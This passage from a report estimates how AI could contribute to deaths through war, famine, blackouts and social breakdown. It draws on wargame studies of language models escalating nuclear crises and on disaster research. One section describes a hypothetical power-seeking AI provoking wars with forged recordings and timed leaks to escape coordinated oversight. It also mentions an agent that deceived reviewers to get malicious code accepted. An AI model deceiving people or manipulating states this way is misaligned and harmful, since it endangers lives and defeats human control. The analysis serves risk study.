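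The Terrans face the same pressure to act early as the two states, but they fear the machine itself, not the country that owns it. The killing starts before any artilect has harmed anyone. De Garis reached his enormous death toll partly by extending the trend in deaths from major wars, but no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War. His scenario also requires two loose groups of people with shared opinions to become armies. Most disputes about technology end in laws, boycotts or reluctant acceptance, and a government that shared the Terrans' fears could close laboratories in its own country without killing anyone.

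### An AI that sets people against each other

An AI seeking power might want its opponents to fight each other, because governments that worked together could search data centres and cut off their electricity. A war would keep those governments busy, and they might hand more of their weapons and planning to AI in order to win.

Such an AI would probably start with an existing quarrel, because enemies are easier to provoke into fighting than friends. It might give one side a forged recording of the other preparing an attack, or leak a genuine document when it would do the most harm. The first side would put its forces on alert, and the other side's satellites would detect real military preparations. Once people had died, both sides would have a real grievance, and the AI could stop interfering. Human leaders would make the final decision without knowing who supplied the evidence. They could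 stop the escalation by checking where the evidence came from, speaking to each other directly or letting neutral inspectors look.

People have tricked one another into war without AI. In July 1870 the Prussian chancellor Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a conversation between his king and the French ambassador to make it sound as though each had insulted the other. He gave it to the press, and France declared war six days later. The trick worked because the two countries were already close to fighting. Bismarck wanted the war and expected to win it, but an AI that set off a large war would risk destroying the power stations and chip factories it needs.

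No known AI system has started a war this way. The agent that invented a reviewer did deceive several people at once, but it did so to get its malicious code accepted.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a mathematical model of why people threatened by the same thing fail to unite. The players are two movements made up of people and companies, not the AI itself. One movement wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers, and the other wants to let AI replace them.

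The first movement has *m* separate groups and the second has *n*. Each movement divides its strength equally among its groups, and the second movement is *s* times as strong overall. They fight a series of battles along a line. Each victory moves the front one step towards the loser's end, and a movement that is pushed all the way back has lost. In the simplest version, a side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength of one of its groups. The first movement's chance *q* of winning the whole conflict is then

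q = (1 − kᵐ) / (1 − kᵐ⁺ⁿ), where k = sm/n

or m/(m + n) if k is exactly 1. If the opponent is a single bloc with twice the total strength, the first movement wins 33 percent of the time when it is united, 24 percent when it is split in two, and 17 percent when it is split in three. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent.

In the model, a movement can do better by splitting, because each extra group gives it another step to fall back before it loses. Against 15 small groups whose combined strength equals its own, a united movement wins 93 percent of the time, while one split in three wins 99 percent.

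The second part of the model asks whether the groups would agree to unite. Uniting costs each member *c*, and each member values victory at *V*, which is smaller for people who care less about the future. A member gains from unity only if

(q when united − q when divided) × V > c

With the strong opponent above, uniting three groups raises the chance of victory by about 17 percentage points. A member who values victory at 100 would therefore give up to about 17 on the same scale to unite. Someone who expects to lose anyway, or doesn't believe the threat is serious, would give up less. Park and Tegmark blame disunity on short-sightedness, naivety, collaboration with the other side, defeatism and complacency. They argue that AI companies encourage it by playing down future dangers while some people are already losing their livelihoods.

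A scheming AI could exploit the same inequality by persuading each country that the threat is small or that cooperation is hopeless. The model explains why governments might leave one another to face an AI alone, but it explains very little about how they would come to kill each other. Groups in the same movement never fight one another in the model; they only fail to help. A "battle" may be a lawsuit or a strike, and the equations don't include deaths. Park and Tegmark also apply their diagram to Napoleon's wars against a divided coalition, but those armies were already at war with France.

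### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in a crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a planned action, and then chose its actual one, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time, and the options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

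At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a player at least threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two appearances.

| Model | Used tactical weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
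| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its appearances in games without a deadline and in every appearance in games with one. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves, which included threats and alerts. No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne adds that the models showed little horror at all-out nuclear war, although he had reminded them of its consequences.

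The last column of the table includes accidents. The software sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to imitate the confusion of war, and only the player who had made the move knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a broader campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the software turned both into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, objects that such accidents shouldn't count as the model's behaviour. Payne explains them beside his figures, but anyone who reads only the table would think GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war in the tournament.

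The accidents are still useful for studying misread signals. In one game, Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to keep its gains. A leader who did the same would give up a chance to correct that impression over the hotline.

The rules also rewarded aggression. The player who took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A player who made concessions could expect to lose, and got no credit for keeping citizens alive. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found much more restraint in their own games, where AI players wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. Two nuclear states in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when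 the researchers told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the objective or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of the texts they are trained on. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use their weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on these texts may learn the exaggerated threats without the doubts that governments keep private. League and Dawson saw a clear example of such imitation in some Napoleonic games, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever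 the situation on the board.

Models were less aggressive in a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. Just over half the scenarios concerned escalation, and in those every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

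These figures are closer to Payne's than they look, because he counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in his tournament had about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 48 percent of games would include at least one. That is about half of Payne's 95 percent, so the rules, the pressure or the models must account for the rest.

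The answers in the larger test were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on 24 percent of the escalation questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked such a system once would be wrong to assume that it would give the same answer again. In otherwise identical situations, the models chose nuclear threats or strikes 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though that may partly reflect real differences in military doctrine.

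These results don't show that models are more warlike than people, because the studies had no human players facing the same choices. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) does compare the two, though with students and in milder crises. It gave six models the same briefings and options as student teams in four simulations. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second, which only three of the simulations had. All the models chose more severe actions as the crises went on, while the students escalated moderately.

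*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five older models. All of them showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in a few cases they used nuclear weapons. Later studies found broadly the same thing, which makes it harder to dismiss as a weakness of early models, but they differ on how often escalation happens.

Unlike a move in a game, a real order to launch passes through several people, who can ask questions, delay or refuse. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear decisions. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence of how models behave, not of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne largely accepts this. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI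 really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he points out that armed forces already use such systems for advice.

For that advice to cause a war, a model would have to recommend escalation, staff would have to pass the recommendation to a leader, and the leader would have to choose a more dangerous action than they would have without it. The experiments test only the first step. A better experiment would give AI advice to some officials in a crisis game but not to others, and compare how often each group went to war.

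### Would the states have fought anyway?

To decide how much of a war was due to AI, we should apply the but-for rule and compare the war with what would have happened without the AI. People make almost all the final decisions in conflicts that AI sets off, so counting deaths by who acted last will attribute most of the violent ones to humans.

If the Soviet Union had launched its missiles in September 1983, both the false alarm and the two countries' decades of building weapons and distrusting each other would have been necessary to start the war that night. It is less clear that a preventive attack over AI would depend on AI, because rivals who fight over it this year might otherwise have fought over an island the next. An AI that copied Bismarck might change only the date of a war, though a delay can save lives if the two sides use it to settle their quarrel.

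An example with invented numbers can separate AI's effect on whether a war starts from its effect on how many people the war kills. Suppose a crisis has a 2 percent chance of ending in war without AI and a 5 percent chance with it. If AI never prevents a war that would otherwise have happened, there is a 60 percent chance that a war that breaks out with AI would not have happened without it. Suppose also that the war would have killed 1 million people without automated weapons and kills 5 million with them. AI then added 5 million deaths if it caused the war and 4 million if it only made the war worse. On average, it added 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 million of the 5 million deaths, even if soldiers fired every shot.

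AI might also reduce the risk of war in the same crisis, for example from 2 percent to 1 percent, by improving warning systems or inspections. The people saved would not appear on any casualty list. A count of violent deaths would also not include all the deaths from a nuclear war, since famine could later kill many people in countries that took no part.

Under Hart and Honoré's test for blame, a leader who launches an attack because of a false alarm doesn't break the chain of causes, because the leader is as badly misinformed as the technician at the gas valve. The same is true of a leader whom an AI has tricked with a forged recording, and in that case the intent rule also counts the deaths against the AI, because the AI intended the war. A government that bombs a rival's data centres after months of discussion does break the chain if it understood the situation correctly, because it chose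 the war itself and the AI only gave it a reason.

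## Deaths from hunger, disease and lost services

A war that AI sets off would also kill people who are never shot or bombed. If a missile wrecks a city's waterworks, a girl who drinks from the river may die of cholera a month later. This is a deprivation death. No act of killing caused it, so the last-act rule counts it against neither machines nor people. But an AI system may have raised the false alarm that started the war, a general may have chosen the target, and a mayor may have failed to buy spare pumps. If changing any one of these would have saved her, the but-for rule counts her death against all three.

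Sieges are harder to classify. Soldiers who turn food lorries back from a surrounded town don't shoot anyone, but they may want the people inside to starve. Deaths count as machine-inflicted when an AI system takes away the land or water that people need, so it is consistent to count deliberate starvation by an army as killing by people. War statistics usually put deaths from hunger under "indirect deaths", whether or not the starvation is deliberate.

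### How many die for each person killed in a war

The best-known estimate comes from the Small Arms Survey (2008), a Geneva research centre that worked on it for the Geneva Declaration, an agreement between governments to reduce armed violence. It found that between three and 15 people die indirectly for each person who dies violently. It estimated at least 200,000 indirect deaths a year, compared with about 52,000 recorded violent deaths a year in armed conflicts between 2004 and 2007. *Beyond the Battlefield* (Alda and Mc Evoy, 2017) reports that the same researchers proposed four indirect deaths for every violent one as a cautious worldwide average.

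Almost nobody counts these deaths one by one. Researchers usually estimate them by subtraction:

indirect deaths = all deaths − violent deaths − deaths expected without the war

The last term has to come from peacetime records, which many war zones lack. Studies also often don't complete the subtraction. *Measuring conflict related mortality in ten countries of the WHO Eastern Mediterranean*, a review of research on wars between 2004 and 2024, found that only 3 of the 43 studies that measured indirect deaths gave them as a separate figure. Published categories also don't perfectly match the ones in this report. Alda and Mc Evoy define indirect deaths as non-violent, but their diagram of causes includes homicides, which would count here as induced conflict.

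Later estimates are much higher. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* cites a 2020 analysis that put indirect deaths from more than 1,100 conflicts between 1990 and 2017 at 29.4 million, or about a million a year. That is about 20 times the roughly 50,000 deaths recorded each year in the same period, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the smaller one covers only recorded deaths in conflicts that involved a state.

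In *How Many Global Deaths from Arms?*, Kopel, Gallant and Eisen (2010) complained that the Geneva Declaration's researchers withheld the calculations behind their report's figures and used unclear definitions. They also argued that governments' abuses explain indirect deaths better than weapons do. They were campaigning against an arms trade treaty that the report's sponsors wanted, so neither side was neutral. Their complaint about the calculations is still fair, because nobody can check the figures without them.

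In July 2024, three doctors writing in the Lancet applied the four-to-one average to the official toll of about 37,000 in Gaza and suggested that the war might eventually cause up to 186,000 deaths. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, later sent teams to 2,000 households. The teams asked who had lived there on the day before the war began and recorded what had happened to each of the 9,729 people named. The study estimated 75,200 violent deaths and 16,300 non-violent deaths up to 5 January 2025. About 7,700 people would have died anyway, which left 8,540 indirect deaths, with a margin of error from 4,540 to 12,500, or about one indirect death for every nine violent ones.

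The survey doesn't completely refute the doctors, who were writing about deaths that might come months or years later. The teams couldn't enter the north of the territory or Rafah, and they couldn't interview households in which everyone had died. Conditions got worse after the survey, and a famine was declared in Gaza City in August 2025. Spagat and colleagues think the share of non-violent deaths has probably risen since the survey. But the survey shows that a war can kill tens of thousands of people violently before hunger and disease kill as many.

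The table gives ratios calculated from figures in Spagat and colleagues for the first three wars, Alda and Mc Evoy for Darfur, and *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* for Congo.

| War | Indirect deaths per violent death |
|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0.02 |
| Gaza, October 2023 to January 2025 | 0.1 |
| Yemen, 2015–19 | 0.5 |
| Darfur, 2003–08 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | about 19 |

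The highest ratio is almost a thousand times the lowest, and the ratio can also change greatly within a single war. In the first months of the Darfur conflict, nearly three times as many people died violently as indirectly. Between April and December 2004 there were four or five indirect deaths for each violent one, and from mid-2006 there were ten or more. The killing had slowed, but people who had fled their homes kept dying of disease. Alda and Mc Evoy conclude that indirect deaths depend mainly on how many people have recently fled and whether aid reaches them, not on the number of violent deaths.

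We therefore can't take a ratio from a war and apply it to an AI failure. A blackout may cause no violent deaths, and multiplying zero by four would give an estimate of zero indirect deaths, even if many people died because they lost services. It makes more sense to start with the people who depend on a service. *Modelling excess mortality from non-communicable diseases during wartime* does this for long-term illnesses in Gaza by simulating the patients with each disease, assuming what fraction still gets treatment, and applying different death rates to treated and untreated patients. In an invented example, 10,000 patients each have a 1 percent chance of dying in a month with treatment and 10 percent without it. If half of them lose their treatment, 550 die that month instead of 100.

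A high risk of death in a small group may add little to the total death toll. Spagat and colleagues cite a finding that about 40 percent of Gaza's dialysis patients died or left. With 1,000 to 2,000 such patients, that would be at most 400 to 800 deaths in a population of over two million. A failure has to disrupt something everybody needs, such as food or water, to kill millions.

### Famine after a nuclear war

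In a large nuclear war, hunger would probably kill far more people than the bombs. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the ground for about a decade. Computer models of the climate, crops and fisheries gave the following estimates in 2022.

| War | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
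| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Only the direct deaths can be clearly traced to a final act that caused them. Most of the famine deaths would be in countries that had taken no part in the war.

The modellers assumed that the wars would produce from 5 million tonnes of soot in the smallest to 150 million in the largest. They used a climate model to estimate how the soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight, and a crop model to estimate the resulting harvests of maize, rice, wheat and soybeans. In the largest war, the calories from these crops fell by about 90 percent within three or four years. The modellers then divided each country's food so that as many people as possible got 1,911 calories a day and everyone else got nothing. The last column shows the number of people who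 got nothing.

Those numbers depend on what people would do. The modellers assumed that countries would stop trading food, that stored food would run out in the first year, and that farmers would give half of their animals' grain to people. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the grain that now goes to animals, there would be enough for everyone even after the larger war between India and Pakistan. The same war and crop losses could therefore lead to 2.5 billion people starving or none. A but-for count would have to include the governments that banned exports as well as those that launched the missiles.

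The models also leave out radioactive soil and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse, and new crops and greenhouses, which would ease it. They don't subtract the people the bombs had already killed.

Critics have challenged the predictions of both darkness and famine. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a fire after a nuclear explosion and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the planet for long. Alan Robock and other climate scientists replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel to be typical. Without soot in the upper atmosphere, there would be no global famine of this kind. Morgan Rivers and colleagues, several of them at ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, accept that the sky would darken but argue that rationing, continued trade and foods such as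 seaweed could feed everyone even after the largest war. Their plan requires working ports and factories, and a good deal of cooperation between governments soon after a nuclear war.

Even under the worst estimate in the table, about a billion people would still have food. This is consistent with the RAND team's judgement in Scientific American that a nuclear war would most likely not cause human extinction.

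### What power cuts have done so far

Failed services have killed far fewer people where there was no war. On 14 August 2003 New York City lost power for up to 29 hours. In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated the effect using a statistical model of the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 that allowed for weather, season and long-term trends. Deaths from accidents were 122 percent higher than the model predicted, and deaths from disease were 25 percent higher. In total, about 90 more people died than predicted, or roughly one in every 90,000 residents. The number of deaths didn't dip afterwards, so the blackout didn't simply kill people who would have died a few days later.

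Most of the disease deaths would not have been identifiable from death certificates, since a heart attack on a dark staircase looks like any other heart attack. The official count of 246 deaths after the 2021 Texas storm has the same problem. The BuzzFeed reporters who thought the true toll was several times higher compared all deaths in the state, excluding those attributed to Covid, with the number expected from earlier years. They found about 700 more deaths than expected in the worst week, with a range of 426 to 978. Their method can't separate people who died because the heating failed from people who would have died in the cold anyway.

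On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, in most places for less than a day. News reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, including those of a family who breathed generator fumes and a woman whose breathing equipment stopped. These are individually reported cases, so the count isn't comparable with the 90 deaths in New York. Around 1,500 people die in the two countries on an average day, and that number varies by about 40 in either direction by chance. Eight extra deaths would not be visible in the daily totals, and even several dozen would be hard to distinguish from chance.

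All three power cuts were short, and people outside the affected area could help. We can learn from them who dies first when the electricity stops, but very little about the second month of a long power cut.

### How an AI failure could get that far

The New York blackout began when alarm software, which wasn't AI, failed in the control room of an Ohio power company. The operators relied on it to alert them to problems and didn't notice that it had stopped working. Over the next hour and a half, several power lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. Their load moved to other lines, which shut down in turn, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

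That was a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. Services can also fail together because they all rely on the same thing. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks all had trouble that morning, but the update crashed the hospitals' computers directly, not through the airlines' computers. Engineers can stop a cascade by cutting the link between two networks, but that doesn't fix a shared fault, because both networks still run the same software.

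Sienicki and Sienicki point out that AI could make essential institutions more likely to fail together if they depend on the same models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions. In an invented example, ten services each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten run on one AI model and fail only when it does, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and a manager who looked only at one service's record would see no difference.

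The two kinds of failure can also combine. A bad update might stop the controllers of the power grid and the telephone network at the same time. The power cut would shut down the water pumps, and without telephones engineers couldn't organise repairs.

How many people die depends largely on how long stocks last compared with how long repairs take. If a clinic has fuel for three days, a two-day power cut does its patients no harm. A four-day cut leaves them without treatment for one day and an eight-day cut for five, so doubling the length of the cut multiplies the time without treatment by five. Shops and factories that keep only a few days' supplies save money in normal times, but a computer failure will cause food shortages sooner.

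People can sometimes take over from machines. In December 2015 hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening switches remotely. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the workers knew how to use them. If a company lets an AI controller run its network for ten years, it may still have the controls but no workers who can use them, because the skilled ones retire and nobody trains replacements. Practice would also seem like a waste of money while the AI worked well.

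Repair can be much slower when a failure damages equipment. Engineers may be able to restore an old version of a program in hours, but a new large transformer often takes more than a year to arrive. An AI failure that only switched equipment off would therefore be far less dangerous than one that burnt it out. A misaligned AI that did the damage deliberately could target the equipment that takes longest to replace.

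No AI failure has yet disrupted many essential services at once and killed large numbers of people. Each step towards such a disaster has happened separately, mostly with simpler software, but engineers and officials contained each failure before supplies ran out.

### Would a year without electricity kill most Americans?

Congress set up a commission to study electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics over a wide area. In its 2008 report on infrastructure, the commission warned that many people might die if large parts of the power grid failed for a long time, but it did not calculate what share of the population that would be. People who worry about the grid often say that a year without electricity would kill up to 90 percent of Americans, and this figure is usually credited to the commission.

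The estimate that an electromagnetic pulse attack could kill 90 percent of Americans within a year came from a novel, though by 2017 it sounded like a research finding. At a hearing in July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described reading the manuscript of William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which nine out of ten Americans are dead a year after such an attack. He asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, whether that was realistic. Graham said he thought it was in the correct range. He admitted that there was no experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, and reasoned that about 30 million could probably survive in a basically rural economy. In 2017, Graham and a colleague, Peter Pry, told Congress that an attack could kill up to 90 percent of Americans within a year.

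The census counted about 31 million people in the United States in 1860, which fits Graham's guess. But it counted 76 million in 1900, when very few homes had electricity. If that many could survive today, 75 percent of Americans would die. However, Americans in 1900 had horses, hand pumps and farming skills that most Americans today lack. The calculation also compares two settled economies and leaves out the year in between, when people would have to avoid starving while they adapted.

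The closest real case is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed most of the grid in September 2017 and the last customers waited nearly eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University compared deaths up to February 2018 with the number expected from earlier years, allowing for people who had left the island, and estimated 2,975 extra deaths. A household survey led by researchers at Harvard estimated 4,645 by the end of 2017, with a range of 793 to 8,498. Even the top of that range is about a quarter of one percent of the population. Many of those deaths had causes besides the power cut, such as blocked roads and damaged houses.

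Puerto Rico got fuel, food and generators from outside, and the power came back district by district. A whole continent without electricity might get very little help, so the island's experience doesn't rule out a much higher death toll. New York's experience doesn't rule it out either. If the city's 90 extra deaths had recurred daily for a year, about 0.4 percent of its people would have died, but this estimate is valid only if the taps and shops had kept working.

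A healthy adult can live for several weeks without food but only a few days without water. If no pump, lorry or harvester worked for a year, most Americans could well die. But the 90 percent figure would be right only if 300 million people, with every reason to restart those machines, failed to do so almost everywhere for months. Neither the novel nor Graham's answer gives evidence that they would.

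## Violence after shortages, unemployment and breakdown

In William Forstchen's novel about America without electricity, an armed gang attacks a starving town. Many people expect the same kind of violence in a real collapse. Some writers on AI and jobs make a similar assumption. Chin, for example, describes mass unemployment leading to the breakdown of society. Any killing that followed would be induced conflict.

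This violence would become a catastrophe only if AI caused a serious shortage or took away many people's incomes, the shortage or lost income made people violent, and the violence killed on a large scale. Each step can happen without leading to the next, since people in a city can go hungry without turning violent, and a riot can wreck hundreds of shops but kill almost nobody.

An AI failure could certainly cause a shortage, since much simpler software has helped cause regional blackouts. The evidence on whether AI would cause people to lose income is newer and less clear. But most of the doubt is about whether hardship makes people violent and how far the violence spreads.

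### How people behave in the first days

American researchers began studying disasters in the late 1940s, when the government wanted to know whether people would panic after a nuclear attack. By the 1960s they had found that panic was not a problem in disasters and that people mostly helped one another, according to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006).

Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, summarised four decades of this work, including more than 535 field studies by his own research centre. Survivors were frightened, but they looked for their relatives and dug out their neighbours. They typically rescued over 90 percent of the people who needed rescuing, and crime almost always fell. Panic was possible only with an unusual combination of a sudden threat to life in a small space, a way out that might soon close, and nobody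 nearby who could help. A nightclub fire fits that description much better than a blackout.

After disasters, people hear about looting far more often than it happens. In *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (1994), Quarantelli reported that 70 to 90 percent of people in a stricken area typically hear stories of looting, though often there is not a single case. He also pointed out that surveys of residents don't show a hidden crime wave, as they might if crime figures fell only because the police were too busy to record crimes. Domestic violence, which soldiers guarding shops would not prevent, is an important exception. According to Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths*, both domestic violence and reports of it increase after disasters.

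These findings come mainly from rich Western countries and from emergencies that lasted days, with help on the way. Quarantelli considered catastrophes that overwhelm more than one community a different kind of event, so we can learn little from his research about the third month of a continent-wide blackout.

The best-known exception among American disasters is the island of St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, where large-scale looting broke out after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Quarantelli went there to find out why, and Tierney and colleagues describe his explanation. The storm had destroyed most of the buildings and left the police almost useless, and nobody knew when help would come. The island already had a high crime rate and deep resentment between classes and races. Other places that Hugo hit hard had no such looting.

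A long AI failure could reproduce several of those conditions at once, particularly if telephones stopped working and people couldn't find out whether help was coming. St. Croix is therefore a better guide to such a failure than the average hurricane. But it is only one island, and people there were mostly stealing goods, which is much less serious than killing each other for food.

### New York's blackouts of 1977 and 2003

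New York lost power for about a day in July 1977 and again in August 2003. The failures were similar, but people behaved very differently.

| | July 1977 | August 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Power failed | about 9:30 in the evening | shortly after 4 in the afternoon |
| Full restoration took | 25 hours | up to 29 hours |
| Arrests | 3,776 | about 850 |

In 1977 looters damaged or emptied about 1,600 shops, and firefighters attended more than a thousand fires. Slate's *Where Have All the Looters Gone?* (2003) describes people tearing the grates off shops with crowbars and driving 50 new Pontiacs out of a Bronx showroom. The police passed up some arrests so that they could contain the crowds.

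During the 2003 blackout, New Yorkers shared candles and danced in the street. The New York Sun's *Sea Change* reports 850 arrests that day, about 250 of which the police tied to the blackout, compared with about 950 on an average summer day. The police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, initially said there had been only one incident of looting, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). But he later told Police Magazine, for *When the Lights Went Out*, that officers had arrested 162 people for looting that night.

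Darkness may have helped the looters of 1977 get started, but it can't have been enough to cause the looting, because the blackout of November 1965 lasted through the night without widespread looting. The 1977 looters also carried on into the next day. Daylight is still one explanation for why there was less looting in 2003, when the police had about four hours to prepare before dark and shopkeepers were still in their shops.

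Kelly credited his officers, who went quickly to the areas where he expected trouble. They probably prevented some thefts, but he was not a neutral judge, and his explanation is difficult to test. Tierney and colleagues describe the circular reasoning that often follows a disaster, in which the authorities send troops to prevent looting, no looting happens, and everyone credits the troops. Police departments elsewhere also reported a quiet night. Cleveland police made 39 arrests instead of the usual 50 or so, although arrests for breaking and entering rose by about a dozen.

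Other people thought the attacks of September 2001 had made New Yorkers more willing to help each other. Slate says this may have contributed, but gives more weight to changes in the city itself. In 1977 New York had very high unemployment and many neighbourhoods where crime seemed out of control. By 2003 the city, including its poorer districts, was in much better condition.

Differences between neighbourhoods in 1977 offer some support for that view. They all went dark on the same hot night, so neither the weather nor the hour can explain why some had more looting than others. Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues (1987), in *Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City*, found more looting where there was more unemployment, violent crime and distrust of the police, and less where residents were close and supported each other. Wohlenberg (1982), in *Geography of Civility Revisited*,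 found that the number of poor people in a zone accounted for half the variation in the number of looted shops, though zones with more people may have had both more poor people and more shops to loot. He also warned that the people the police caught were not typical of the looters, so the arrest records are a poor guide to who took part.

Poverty, crime and distrust of the police tend to occur in the same places, so we can't tell from these studies which mattered most. But the studies suggest that a city's condition before a blackout matters more than the blackout itself. The same AI failure could therefore lead to a riot in one city and street parties in another.

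Even the riot during the 1977 blackout killed few people. Three died in fires, and a drugstore owner shot a man leading looters into his shop. Crowd behaviour is also a poor guide to how dangerous a blackout is. The peaceful blackout of 2003 led to roughly 90 extra deaths, most of them from illness.

### When officials expect disorder

Belief in a violent mob can lead to deaths even if there is no mob. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, newspapers described armed gangs taking over the city. *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades* (Sun, 2013) recounts that the police superintendent claimed "little babies" were being raped in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands of people had taken shelter. Reports of multiple murders there turned out to be groundless. *Disaster mythology*, a study of the looting reports, found that most appeared to repeat second-hand accounts.

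Some people did loot, some of them for food, water and nappies. Tierney and colleagues, writing within months of the flood, said nobody had solid figures on how much looting took place or how it compared with ordinary crime in the city. Officials acted on the stories anyway. Within three days of the storm, the governor and the mayor ordered the police to pursue lawbreakers instead of concentrating on rescue. Tierney and colleagues say this directly affected the survival chances of people who were stranded and dying, but don't estimate how many died as a result.

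If a person drowns because rescue boats have gone to look for looters, that counts as a deprivation death, even though fear of violence helped to cause it. In other cases officials killed people directly. Six days after the storm, police officers shot six unarmed civilians on the city's Danziger Bridge, killing two. The Justice Department's *New Orleans Police Officers Convicted of Civil Rights Violations* (2011) announced the conviction of five officers for the shootings and the cover-up. A judge later overturned the convictions because prosecutors had posted anonymous comments about the case online, but all five then pleaded guilty, according to the ABA Journal's *5 ex-police officers admit guilt, get greatly reduced sentences*.

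*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) distinguishes between leaders who fear that the public will panic, leaders who cause a panic and leaders who panic themselves. Any of them could make an AI failure deadlier. A mayor who expects riots may delay a warning that the water is unsafe, or send armed guards to food depots that need drivers. Ordinary people make the same mistake when they ignore an evacuation order to protect their property from looters.

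### Hunger, heat and lost income

People may share what they have when a shortage lasts a week but fight over it when the shortage lasts a year. No experiment can test this, but natural changes in weather and prices come close to one.

Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies of climate and violence in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013). They measured changes in climate in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the weather in a place normally varies. For each standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall, the median estimates were a 4 percent rise in violence between individuals and a 14 percent rise in conflict between groups. In a later review, the same researchers put the average effects of higher temperatures at 2.4 and 11.3 percent.

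A 14 percent increase is relative to a country's existing risk, so it would raise a 3 percent chance of civil conflict in an average year to about 3.4 percent. That difference matters a good deal across many countries and decades, but peace is still by far the most likely outcome in any one country.

In *One Effect to Rule Them All?* (2014), Halvard Buhaug and 25 other researchers argued that Hsiang and his colleagues had combined forms of violence with different causes, counted overlapping studies as independent and chosen an unrepresentative sample. Buhaug's group did its own analysis and found no clear overall effect on civil conflict. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied that this analysis contained mistakes, and that correcting them produced results consistent with their original findings.

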